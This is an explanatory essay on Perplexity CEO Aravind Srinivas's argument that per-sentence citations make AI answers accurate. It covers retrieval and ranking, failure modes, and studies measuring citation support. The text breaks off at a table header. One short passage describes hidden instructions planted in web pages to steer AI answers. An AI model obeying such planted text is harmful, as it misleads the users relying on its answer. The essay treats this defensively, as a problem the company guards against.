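# Aravind Srinivas on citations, hallucination and accuracy as the basis of trustworthy AI

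## Srinivas's case for citations, accuracy and curiosity

Aravind Srinivas is the chief executive of Perplexity, a San Francisco AI search company. He grew up in Chennai, earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley and worked at OpenAI for a year before founding Perplexity with three others in 2022. Kahn (2025) reports in *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google* that it launched seven days after OpenAI's ChatGPT. By autumn 2025, the company was valued at $20 billion and answered more than 10 billion queries a year, according to the Polsky Center's *Fireside Chat with Perplexity AI’s Aravind Srinivas Offers Look into the Future*. Srinivas has made largely the same argument for it since the start, that an AI system becomes accurate and trustworthy when it writes only what it can find in sources and shows the reader which source supports each sentence.

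A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Likely words can still form a false sentence, so these models hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements as fact. The first ChatGPT had no access to the web and answered only from what it had absorbed in training. Perplexity searched the web before it answered. Srinivas calls such a product an answer engine because it returns a written, cited answer rather than a list of links, as a search engine does. Grounding means tying what the model writes to documents the system has retrieved rather than to what the model memorised in training. An inline citation is a numbered link beside a sentence, which should lead to the page that supports it.

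### The health insurance bot

In June 2024, Srinivas recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*) that Perplexity's first employee wanted health insurance, but he did not know what a deductible was. Google was little help because insurers bid heavily for those searches. So the founders connected GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, to Slack and asked it their questions. They could not tell whether its answers were right, and some were wrong.

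Srinivas and one of his co-founders had both come out of academic research, and they asked themselves what had stopped them from writing nonsense in their own papers. Senior colleagues had given Srinivas a rule with his first paper: every sentence needs a citation to another peer-reviewed paper or to an experimental result in the paper itself, and anything else is opinion. For a chatbot, the rule became to "force it to only say things that it can find on the internet", and to find them in several sources. Wikipedia, they realised, already worked this way. Someone who edits an article there has to supply a source, and not just any source. (Srinivas said the source must be "notable". Wikipedia's own word is "reliable"; notability is its test for whether a subject deserves an article.)

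In 2025 he told Kahn a different version, in which the founders already had a prototype that summarised several websites. When they tried their insurance questions on it, it "started answering all these questions really well". In this version the company's mission came from a success, whereas he told Fridman it came from a failure. The two accounts could describe successive prototypes. 404 Media's *Perplexity’s Origin Story* reports a third version, also from Srinivas, in which the company began with a demo that ran on Twitter data, which the founders had scraped through fake academic accounts with AI-generated research proposals. He has been more consistent about the citation rule, which he gave in nearly the same words in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

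The rule is somewhat less strict in Perplexity than in academic journals. Scientists may cite peer-reviewed work or their own experiments, but in a June 2025 interview at Stanford, introduced by McDowell (2025), Srinivas asked only that each sentence come from a web source with "some amount of domain authority or trust score". Journals use referees to enforce the rule, whereas Perplexity's model adds footnotes, as Srinivas told Fridman, "because it's been instructed to do so". He also said the academic rule forces authors to write only what is right, but a sentence can follow the rule and still be false if it accurately reports a mistaken page.

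### Three separate claims

Srinivas tends to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that grounding reduces hallucination, that links let readers check an answer, and that accuracy earns trust.

Srinivas's early statements about grounding were fairly modest. In early 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI*, he described the first release as Google results plus GPT-3.5, a combination that wrote about three sentences and "only tries to say stuff that's already been presented in these links". In June 2024 he told Fridman that hallucinations "will drop exponentially" as models improved and the company's stored copy of the web grew fresher and more detailed. (The claim in that episode's introduction that citing sources "significantly reduces LLM hallucinations" is Fridman's.) A year later he gave Kahn a reason why rivals would struggle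 to keep up. ChatGPT also has to write poetry and brainstorm marketing ideas, he said, so for OpenAI "hallucination is a feature", while for Perplexity "hallucination is a bug". This argument is about what a company chooses to optimise, but Perplexity launched on OpenAI's own model and now uses models from several firms, so it starts from whatever compromise those firms strike between invention and accuracy.

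Srinivas said in early 2023 that people loved Perplexity's links because "they can verify what the model is saying", and that they could read the linked pages themselves when the model erred. He added that someone "lazy" who already trusts Perplexity can ignore the links and just read the answer. In a January 2024 blog post quoted by Contrary Research, he promised reliable answers with complete sources and "no need to click". The company's product copy on the software site TechSpot instead encourages checking: "Verify the source, check the evidence, and act with confidence." Srinivas also told Fridman about an early debate over whether to keep ordinary search links in a side panel, in case an answer was poor or hallucinated. The company decided against it. Anyone who wanted to explore could still go to Google, and he expected errors to become rarer.

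Srinivas gave his fullest statement on trust in September 2025 on the podcast *Silicon Valley Girl*, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He said Perplexity earns its users' trust "through our accuracy, our speed of improvement, and our marketing". Including marketing was candid, because it can raise trust without making answers more accurate. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, told Kahn that "a generational company" would grow out of the question of how people can trust an AI's answer. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Kahn that consumers still trusted Google's information more than ChatGPT's or Perplexity's. Kahn cites no survey to support this, but if Lai is right, trust depends a good deal on familiarity.

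Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. A service might hallucinate less than a bare chatbot but still cite the wrong page for a true sentence, so a reader who clicks the citation would not learn whether the sentence is true. Readers might also trust a bad answer only because numbered footnotes look scholarly.

### Truth-seeking and curiosity

Srinivas presents accuracy as part of a larger purpose. In the 2023 interview he said he wanted Perplexity to be "the world's most knowledge and truth-centric company", a phrase he modelled on Jeff Bezos's wish for Amazon to be the Earth's most customer-centric one. He explained that anyone else trying to build a truthful source of answers should look to Perplexity as the example. This describes a reputation, with no limit on how often an answer may be wrong and no one named to measure it. In the same interview he gave a second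 aim, "IQ velocity", which meant the most learning in the least time. The two aims conflict when a reader decides whether to open the sources, because checking them uses up the time the product saves.

"The journey begins after you get an answer", Srinivas told Fridman, and he prefers the term "knowledge discovery engine" to "search engine". Perplexity therefore shows related questions under each answer. He said they are there because the answer may not have been good enough, or because it was and the reader wants to go deeper. After ChatGPT appeared, users kept asking Perplexity for a chatbot, but Srinivas did not see why anyone would want to chat with a search engine except to ask a follow-up. The company added suggested questions, saw many people click on them, and only then let users type their own follow-ups.

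Srinivas cites *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, for the philosophy behind this. He takes from it that new knowledge begins with curiosity, a search for explanations that leads to new phenomena or a deeper understanding of what one already knows. But the book is an awkward basis for a citation rule, because Deutsch argues, after Karl Popper, that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism, and that it is a mistake to think a belief needs an authoritative source to justify it. When Srinivas told his Stanford audience that a cited paper serves as "a source of truth", he was close to the view Deutsch rejects. He also describes the links as a way for readers to catch the model's mistakes, which fits Deutsch much better, but only if readers check them.

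At Stanford, he presented the idea in moral terms. He said that when he was growing up in Chennai, people respected the well-read more than the rich. He quoted the investor Charlie Munger on helping others to learn, and said it is "almost like a moral duty for all of us to seek wisdom". He argued that wealth stops motivating people past some threshold but knowledge has no such limit, so everyone should have the tools to pursue it.

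More recently he has distinguished the human part of inquiry from the machine's. Storyboard18's *AI can solve problems but humans decide what matters, says Perplexity CEO* (2026) reports his view that AI is good at solving problems and verifying solutions but does not choose which problems are worth solving, and that no system has yet asked a foundational question purely out of curiosity. In a winter commencement speech at Berkeley, quoted in The American Bazaar, he told graduates that asking questions would be "THE defining skill of your life" and that having the answer had never been the point of their education. Perplexity's related questions complicate this distinction a little, because software writes them. When Fridman tried the feature, Srinivas pointed out with some pleasure that Fridman had not intended to ask those questions.

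### What he concedes

Srinivas has never claimed that citations eliminate hallucination. In early 2023 he acknowledged that some would remain "in certain long-tail scenarios", meaning rare and unusual questions. In June 2024 he told Fridman that people could "always find some queries that Perplexity is hallucinating on", though this would get harder. Earlier in that conversation, Fridman had asked Perplexity to compare itself with Google, and its answer listed accuracy and speed among Perplexity's weaknesses. Fridman wondered aloud whether that was right. Srinivas agreed about speed but did not address accuracy.

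Srinivas made his bluntest admission at Stanford. The interviewer, Aislin Roth, was reading out questions she had typed into Perplexity while preparing, and one was "Is Perplexity ever wrong?" Srinivas interjected, "More than you think." The moment was light and the conversation moved on, so the remark shows his candour but doesn't establish an error rate. He gave no figures for any of these concessions.

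### From answers to actions

In 2025 Srinivas began to use the word "answer" more broadly. At the University of Chicago that autumn he said it could mean an explanation, a summary "or even taking an action", and that "assistant" was the better term. Asked about the future of AI, he offered accuracy as his only prediction, saying "Everything else breaks without it." He added that an assistant that books travel and makes purchases needs reliability, which comes from fixing a thousand bugs that nobody wants to fix. He said the assistant has to be "reliable, accurate, and trustworthy" before the company can make money from it. He did not think it yet gave people something they could not live without, and said "No AI is there."

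The product he had in mind was Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in July 2025, with a built-in assistant that can send emails, fill in forms and book trips. On *Silicon Valley Girl* he had the assistant find a half-remembered remark in a video and play it from that point. He also warned that a recurring task to watch property listings and apply for viewings "doesn't work yet".

In February 2026, Perplexity launched Computer, an agent that carries out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision and assigns each part of the work to one of 19 models. In *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, Goldman (2026) reports Srinivas's argument that Computer is safer and more dependable than OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that typically runs on the user's own machine with broad access to files and passwords. Srinivas likened OpenClaw's approach to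 that of malware. Computer, by contrast, runs in a locked-down cloud environment. Pulse 2.0's *Perplexity Launches Computer, A Multi-Model AI System* relays the company's claim that the system turns to the user "when necessary". These arguments mainly concern the damage a mistake can do, and much less how often the agent makes one.

Srinivas still values accuracy, but he now presents it alongside other goals. Outlook Business (2026) reports that at the COMPUTEX trade show in Taiwan in June 2026, he said the software coordinating Computer's models balances intelligence, accuracy, privacy and cost, partly by running smaller models on the user's own device. In Chicago he had treated accuracy as the basis for everything else, whereas here it was one of four goals to weigh against each other. That may just be sensible engineering, since not every step of a task needs the best model, but the citation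 rule allowed no such trade-offs.

The rule is also hard to apply to an assistant that takes actions. If an assistant books a flight, a footnote can lead to the page that listed the fare, and a link to the airline's confirmation can show that the booking exists. But no source on the web can show that the traveller wanted the Tuesday flight, that the assistant had permission to spend the money, or that it changed nothing else. A reader can check a doubtful sentence before relying on it, but by the time anyone checks an email that the assistant has sent, the recipient may have read it. For actions, an assistant can provide a similar safeguard by pausing for approval before a step that cannot be undone. Srinivas described such a pause on *Silicon Valley Girl*, saying that Comet would find an expensive leather jacket on Amazon but would not place the order directly.

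OpenAI's September 2026 customer story *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems* quotes Srinivas's co-founder Johnny Ho as saying that the company can trust the model with whole systems and "check in on it much less frequently" than with earlier ones. Ho also has the model build small programs that stand in for outside services, so that it can test an application from start to finish. Such tests can catch faults that no citation would reveal, but the same model writes and runs them. Ho's trust resembles that of the reader in 2023 who did not bother with the links, except that the unchecked work now includes changes to live software.

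## How retrieved sources are meant to limit hallucination

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, Srinivas gave his most detailed account of how Perplexity produces an answer. To illustrate his account, suppose someone plans to cycle around Skellan, an invented island, and asks Perplexity, "Do I need to book a place for my bike on the Skellan ferry in July?" The right answer is yes. This year the ferry company began requiring bookings for bicycles from June to August, and it posted the rule on its website.

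### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program named PerplexityBot crawls the web, fetching pages and following their links to find more. Perplexity has to decide which sites to visit and how often to return. How often it returns matters most in the ferry example, because a copy made last autumn won't contain the new rule. Perplexity then extracts the useful text from each page and stores it in an index, the copy of the web that it searches.

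The system looks for pages that match the question. One old method, TF-IDF, scores a page by multiplying the number of times a word occurs on it by log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. If one page in ten contains "book" and one in 100,000 contains "Skellan", each "Skellan" counts five times as much as each "book". Srinivas praised a refinement called BM25, which adds less to the score each time a word is repeated and adjusts for page length. He said it still ranked pages better than most newer methods.

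Those newer methods turn text into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They can match "bike" to "cycle reservations", which a word count would miss. But Srinivas thought it very hard to represent everything on a page in one vector, so Perplexity uses both kinds of search. In January 2025 he told the technology journalist Pastor, in *On Google, You Get Links. On Perplexity, You Get Answers*, that it looks first for keyword matches, then for matching groups of words, then for similar meaning.

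The system then ranks the pages it finds, partly by how recent they are and how much authority their domains have. The balance depends on the question, since one about ferry rules needs a more recent page than one about Roman roads. Srinivas also told Fridman that domains cited by many others deserve some extra weight. Like Google's founders, he took this idea from academic citation.

Perplexity also gives domains trust scores. Srinivas told Pastor that algorithms learn most of these scores, but that the company sometimes lowers one after users report hallucinations. Lowering the score makes sense if the site published something false, but if the model misread an accurate page, it penalises the site for Perplexity's mistake. A score for a whole domain is also imprecise, because a careful newspaper can publish a wrong article and an obscure ferry company knows its own booking rules better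 than anyone.

Finally, the system passes extracts, known as snippets, from the best pages to a language model, which writes the answer and puts a citation beside each sentence. Srinivas said that people lose patience if the right link isn't among Google's first three or four results, but that a model can still pick it out in ninth or tenth place.

### A stricter rule than ordinary RAG

The general technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to write from. In ordinary RAG, the model may still draw on its training as well. Srinivas told Fridman that Perplexity's principle is that "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve". If the documents don't contain enough to answer the question, the response should state that.

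Suppose a user asks about taking a bicycle on the Skellan ferry, and the search finds only a timetable. An ordinary RAG system might add from its general knowledge that foot passengers can usually wheel a bike aboard without booking. Under Srinivas's rule, the system should use only what it retrieved, so it should give the sailing times and say that the sources don't mention bicycles.

He said this approach would "ensure a factual grounding", but moments later he conceded that a model can still add material of its own, and said "I'm not saying it's foolproof". This concession is bigger than he made it sound, because the rule is an instruction, and a model follows it only as reliably as it follows other instructions. None of the stages he described checks the finished sentence against the snippet and blocks it if they disagree. Perplexity's own model, Sonar, was then a version of Meta's Llama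 3 further trained in skills such as summarising and citing. That training should make lapses rarer, but any that occur still reach the reader.

Requiring the model to state when it lacks the information to answer has another weakness. The model must detect that its sources are insufficient, and it is less able to do that if it has misinterpreted them.

### Four ways to get the ferry wrong

Srinivas listed four ways in which a system that uses retrieved sources can still hallucinate. In the first, the system retrieves everything it needs, but the model misreads it. For example, a ferry company's page reads "Bicycles need no booking except from June to August", and the model writes that bicycles need no booking. Srinivas expected better models to fix this.

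In the second case, the snippets are poor. Perplexity's copy of the page may date from last year, or the snippet may end before the page states an exception. The model may also choose a cycling blog over the company's page when the two conflict.

The third source of hallucination Srinivas named is too much detail. Perplexity passes the model the ferry company's entire website, with its rules for motorcycles, freight, school parties and a second route to another island, and the model gives the bicycle rule for the wrong route. Yet Srinivas was also counting on more detailed snippets to reduce hallucinations. Both claims can be right if there is a best snippet length, which presumably differs from question to question.

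In the fourth case, the search returns the wrong documents, perhaps pages about a river ferry at a town also named Skellan. Here Srinivas relied on the model to recognise the problem and reply that it lacked the information.

He left deliberate manipulation off this list, though he had discussed it earlier in the conversation. A site's owner can hide instructions for AI systems in a page's text, where human visitors won't see them. Srinivas's example was an instruction to call Fridman "smart and handsome". He described defending against this as a cat-and-mouse game, partly reactive, as it had been for Google. A model that followed the hidden instructions would still be writing from a retrieved source, as the rule requires.

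### True, supported and drawn from the page

The rule concerns where a sentence comes from, but readers mostly care whether it is true. A citation lets them check only whether a page supports the sentence. A supported sentence is usually true, but the page can be wrong.

If the answer correctly tells the cyclist to book but cites the timetable, it is true but its source doesn't support it. An answer can also match its source and still be wrong, as when it cites last year's rules to say that no booking is necessary and the cyclist then can't board.

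The third case is harder to detect. The model may produce the right policy from its training, or from a blog it doesn't cite, and then cite the ferry company's page because it looks like the proper source. The page supports the sentence, so a reader who clicks will find nothing wrong, but the model still broke Srinivas's rule. The same habit will produce an error when the company changes its policy and the model's training is out of date.

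One can test whether an answer came from a page by using a page whose contents nobody could guess. The technology magazine Wired ran a similar test on Perplexity's chatbot in June 2024. Ramirez-Camara recounts in *Unethical scraping accusations against Perplexity AI keep piling up* that Wired created a website, closed to crawlers, containing only the sentence "I am a reporter with WIRED", and asked the chatbot to summarize it. The chatbot produced a story about a girl following a trail of glowing mushrooms through a magical forest. Wired found no sign in the site's server logs that Perplexity had tried to visit the page.

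In this test the system had no text to misread, so under Srinivas's rule it should have said it had no information. Days later, one of the Wired reporters asked three chatbots to summarise the magazine's article about the test. ChatGPT and Claude guessed from the headline and said they couldn't open the text. Perplexity's chatbot wrote 287 words, including a passage nearly identical to one in the article. It evidently had the text that time, although Wired had tried to keep Perplexity's crawler out.

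Srinivas told Wired that its reporters had "a deep and fundamental misunderstanding" of Perplexity and the internet, but Gizmodo noted that he did not directly dispute their findings. He gave a longer reply in Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*. He said the crawler Wired had traced belonged to another company, which he could not name. He also suggested that Wired had designed its prompts to get the behaviour it reported and that normal users wouldn't see it, and added, "We have never said that we have never hallucinated."

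He has a point about frequency, since few people ask for a summary of a one-sentence website and a single test gives no error rate. But the test showed that the rule could fail completely. In another case from the same report, closer to ordinary use, Perplexity paraphrased a real Wired story and falsely claimed that a California police officer had committed a crime.

### Does grounding lower error?

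The best recent comparison of answers with and without web search covers four of Perplexity's competitors but not Perplexity. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In a controlled experiment, they also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company and let each model decide when to search. When a model searched, they reran the prompt with search off. Another model graded the factuality of both answers on a five-point scale.

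| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Factuality with search | Factuality without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

Search raised the scores of three of the four models by half a point or more and slightly lowered Claude's. The models searched on different prompts, so these results can't be used to rank them. Claude may have searched on many questions it could already answer, but that can't fully explain its lower score, because Grok searched nearly as often and gained half a point.

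Amani and colleagues also broke answers into individual claims and checked each against the pages the system had retrieved. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47 for factuality, while claims supported by no retrieved page averaged 2.84. The gap was wider for Grok (4.40 against 3.40) and narrower for DeepSeek (4.17 against 3.92). Claude averaged 3.92 and 3.31, but there was too little data for the second figure to be precise. In the controlled experiment, claims supported by the adjacent citation again scored higher for all three models that the researchers could compare.

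This fits Srinivas's argument, but it doesn't show that grounding caused the difference. Claims that no page supports may concern more obscure matters. The grader also searched the web, so it could more easily confirm a claim that some page already backed. In the controlled experiment, Claude's supported claims scored 3.00 and its unsupported ones 2.66, yet its answers as a whole scored slightly better without search.

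The grading is also unreliable. Three people checked 30 of the answers from the controlled experiment, and the grading model came within a point of their median factuality score only 67% of the time. The people usually came within a point of one another, but their agreement was only 0.005 on a statistic where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The half-point gains recur across three models and hundreds of prompts, so they are probably real, but Claude's loss of 0.12 is too small to support much of a conclusion.

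The study also found that the systems don't come close to following Srinivas's rule. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the system had cited or retrieved. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages the system retrieved but never cited, depending on the system and setting. Because these figures measure only support, they don't show whether a model took a claim from a page or already had it from training.

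### Perplexity's scores

Perplexity's own evidence consists largely of benchmark results. *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, its February 2025 announcement of a mode that runs dozens of searches to write one report, gave a score of 93.9% on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of several thousand factual questions, each with one short, settled answer. A high score shows that the system can find such facts, but the benchmark doesn't assess full research reports or their citations.

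An outside test isolates Perplexity's search technology. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI systems, began ranking the search services that companies sell to developers. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, answers every question, and only the search service changes. The overall score averages three tests: research questions that often need a list of answers, facts that are hard to find on the web, and 600 factual questions from six fields.

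In the Artificial Analysis results of 22 September, two settings of Perplexity's service had the highest scores, 80 and 79. The same model scored 33 without search. On the 600 factual questions, the better Perplexity setting raised the model's accuracy from 38% to 72%. This is the strongest evidence that Perplexity's index and ranking help a model answer correctly.

It is weaker evidence about hallucination. Artificial Analysis explains in its methodology that it reports accuracy here but not the hallucination rate, because a model with search results "tends to always answer". Suppose a model without search gets 38 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 50. With search, it answers all 100 and gets 72 right. Its accuracy nearly doubles, and its wrong answers rise from 12 to 28. The numbers of wrong and declined answers are invented, but the tendency to always answer is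 the opposite of what Srinivas wants from a model whose sources are thin.

The ranking also gives some idea of how fast search is improving, which bears on Srinivas's 2024 forecast that hallucinations would "drop exponentially". Literally, that means a fall by the same proportion in each period, such as a halving every year. He gave no starting rate or pace, so the forecast is hard to test. By 27 November the top score in the Artificial Analysis ranking had risen to 86, while the no-search score was still 33. Perplexity's better setting appears to have stayed at 80 and slipped to eighth, judging by an entry with matching scores and costs. Nearly all the leader's advantage came from the two research-heavy tests. On the 600 factual questions, the leader got 74% right, two points more than Perplexity in September. Two months is too short to refute a forecast about years, and wrong answers in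 this test may come from GPT-5.6 Luna as well as from the search service. Perplexity's own product uses other models and its own instructions to write the answer and place the citations, and the ranking tests neither.

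## How often Perplexity's citations support its answers

Under Srinivas's citation rule, the link beside a sentence should lead to a page that supports it. A high score on factual questions doesn't show that Perplexity's links do this. Several outside groups have checked the links since 2023 and found failure rates from 15% to 97.5%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they measured.

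### Recall and precision

The standard measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by the Stanford computer scientists Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023). Citation recall is the share of an answer's checkable statements whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to.

Suppose Perplexity tells the cyclist bound for Skellan, the invented island, four things and attaches five citations:

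| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles need a booking from June to August. | 1. Ferry company's bicycle rules | Yes |
| The crossing takes 50 minutes. | 2. Ferry timetable | Yes |
| (same statement) | 3. Cycling blog | No |
| Bicycles travel free. | 4. Ferry company's fares | Yes |
| The car deck has racks for 20 bicycles. | 5. Tourist board's home page | No |

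Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations support their statement, so precision is 60%. Both numbers are needed because an answer can score high on one and low on the other. A system could raise recall by citing hundreds of pages after every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. An answer with one sentence supported by its citation and nine uncited sentences would have 100% precision and 10% recall.

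Some citations support only part of a sentence. If a sentence gives the booking rule and the fare, and one cited page supports the rule while another supports the fare, Liu and colleagues count both citations as good because together they support the whole sentence. If the two pages together leave part of the sentence unsupported, neither counts. They also treat every statement about the outside world as checkable, even that the Pope is Catholic, since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

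In February and March 2023, researchers put 1,450 questions to each of four services, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. The questions came from sources including Google searches, Reddit, how-to guides and an Oxford entrance exam. Citations fully supported 68.7% of Perplexity's statements, the highest recall of the four services. Of its citations, 72.7% supported the statements they were attached to, the second-highest precision after Bing Chat's 89.5%. These figures describe Perplexity when it was a few months old.

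The study also found that services with more accurate citations tended to give answers that people rated less helpful. The correlation was −0.96, but it covers only four services. Liu and colleagues suspected that copying was the reason. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text didn't answer the question. Perplexity's wording was the furthest from its sources. An answer engine's job is largely to rewrite several pages into one readable answer, and that rewriting gives the model more chances to change the meaning.

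### Tests on the news

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested the narrower skill of identifying a news article from an excerpt in February 2025. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, then graded whether it had the right article, publisher and address.

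Perplexity's free version answered 37% of its 200 queries incorrectly, compared with more than 60% for all eight tools combined and 94% for Grok 3, the worst. Perplexity Pro, which cost $20 a month, gave more correct and more incorrect answers than the free version because it declined to answer less often, contrary to Srinivas's rule.

People rarely use Perplexity to find out where a passage came from, as the researchers did in this test. They usually have a question and want an answer with sources. A link to a republished copy of an article counts against a tool in this test, but in an ordinary answer the copy would support a sentence just as well as the original. The researchers also chose only excerpts that Google could trace within its first three results, so the test doesn't measure how often Google would have failed. Some publishers blocked Perplexity's crawler, and for their articles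 declining to answer may have been the best available response. The researchers ran each query only once, and they acknowledge that a second run would probably give different answers.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested assistants under conditions closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions drawn from what their audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists then judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

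| Assistant | Answers judged | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |

Perplexity had the lowest overall rate. Journalists found serious sourcing problems in 15% of its answers, lesser ones in another 29%, and no sourcing problems in just over half.

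The accuracy scores fit poorly with Srinivas's argument. Each assistant had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers, while the share with serious sourcing problems ranged from 15% to 72%. Gemini cited its sources far worse than Perplexity but had significant accuracy problems about as often. If good citation made answers accurate, the two would probably differ more in accuracy.

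Citations should prevent some of the errors Perplexity made. Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, it gave three quotes with links to BBC articles. Two of the quotes appeared in none of the cited articles, and Perplexity had reworded the third. In an answer for the Georgian broadcaster GPB, it correctly reported, as Srinivas's rule requires, that the broadcaster's site had no information on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. From this it falsely concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

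Each prompt in the study included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test. The judges worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism, although the project teams checked every significant issue the judges recorded.

### Faithful citations and suitable sources

A citation can fully support its sentence and still lead to a poor source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both support and source quality with a dataset called CiteTrace. In March and April 2026, they sent 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five companies. They then fetched the cited pages and had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, grade 761,495 pairs of cited text and source.

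To assess fidelity, the judge compared the cited text with the page and graded the text as supported, amplified, contradicted, misattributed or fabricated. Only the last two grades count as failures, and 30.6% of citations received one of them. This cut-off is odd, because a sentence that contradicts its source passes. Another 7.1% of citations exaggerated their source and 1.1% contradicted it, which leaves 61.2% fully supported.

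The researchers scored how suitable each type of publisher is for each subject. For medicine, a government page gets 5 out of 5 and a personal blog gets 1, while a forum gets 5 for programming. Scores of 1 or 2 count as failures, and 27.1% of citations failed. The scores depend on the type of publisher and not the quality of the individual page, so a doctor's excellent blog on medicine fails and a careless government page passes.

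The two Perplexity models in the study were Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro, which works through a problem before answering.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| All ten models | 30.6% | 27.1% |

Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that represent their sources more faithfully tend to choose worse ones. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku fit this pattern well. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media, compared with 13% and 32% for Claude Haiku. Sonar doesn't fit, since it did slightly worse than average on both fidelity and suitability. The trade-off also looks avoidable, because Sonar Reasoning Pro had 16 points fewer fidelity failures than Sonar and only 1.5 points more suitability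 failures.

The researchers attribute most of the differences between models to the companies' search systems. The company that made a model accounts for 88% of the variance in the ten models' average fidelity and 96% in their average suitability. But differences between the models' averages explain less than a tenth of the variation from one citation to the next. Some of the gap between companies may also come from the method. For Perplexity, OpenAI and xAI, the researchers took the two sentences before each citation marker as the cited text, whether or not the citation was meant to cover both. Anthropic's and Google's systems mark the cited passage themselves. The four models with the most fidelity failures all came from OpenAI and xAI.

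In one of the study's examples, all ten models correctly answered that standard fish-oil supplements contain very little vitamin A, but seven of Sonar's eight citations for this failed on fidelity, so a reader could not have confirmed the answer from most of the links. For a question about swimming in dirty water, Sonar cited a probiotics seller's blog for the claim that probiotics help the body resist germs. The page was about chlorine and bromine, so the citation failed on both measures. Sonar did better on a question about unpaid income tax, where it cited the US tax authority's own page and reproduced the form numbers and telephone number correctly.

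The British consumer group Which? found unsuitable links in a similar test of AI tools. When asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity both linked to the free government service but also to companies that charge high fees. Which? notes that advertisements for similar firms also appear around ordinary search results.

The CiteTrace percentages are approximate. The AI judge agreed well with people on fidelity in a sample of 200 citations (0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Seo and colleagues accept that a different judge could shift the absolute rates. They also could not retrieve the pages behind 37% of citations. They call their failure rates lower bounds because forums and blogs, which are frequently unsuitable sources, often blocked their crawler. This is less certain for Perplexity, because about 15% of Sonar's citations led to PDFs, which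 the crawler could not handle. Many of these were official documents or research papers, so leaving them out makes Sonar's sources look worse than they were.

The researchers tested both models through Perplexity's developer API. They gave each model a short, neutral instruction and used only the title of each Stack Exchange post as the question. Perplexity's app may use other models and instructions, so its rates could be higher or lower.

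### Long research reports

Perplexity's worst result is for its Deep Research mode and comes from *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *DeepTRACE* used browser scripts to collect answers and source lists from the public versions of several AI search services. An AI model split each answer into statements and checked every statement against every listed page it could obtain. This test is more lenient than citation recall because a statement passes if any listed page supports it, even one cited elsewhere in the answer.

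According to the New Scientist figures in BroBible's *Study*, 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's Deep Research had no support in its own sources, compared with 74.6% for You.com's equivalent. For Perplexity's ordinary search, 31% of statements were unsupported.

One reason for caution is that the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts on the same 100 checks, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. But an unreliable judge doesn't easily explain the gap between one Perplexity product's score of 31% and the other's 97.5%.

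The 97.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the deep-research systems. A statement with an accurate citation can't also be unsupported. If Perplexity was within that range, almost all its citations must have been attached to a few statements, leaving the rest of the report with very few. That would be strange for a company whose rule is to cite a source for every sentence. A fault in collecting the reports or their source lists could produce the same figure, and someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

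### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

| Study | Task | Perplexity product | Unit counted | Judge | Failure rate |
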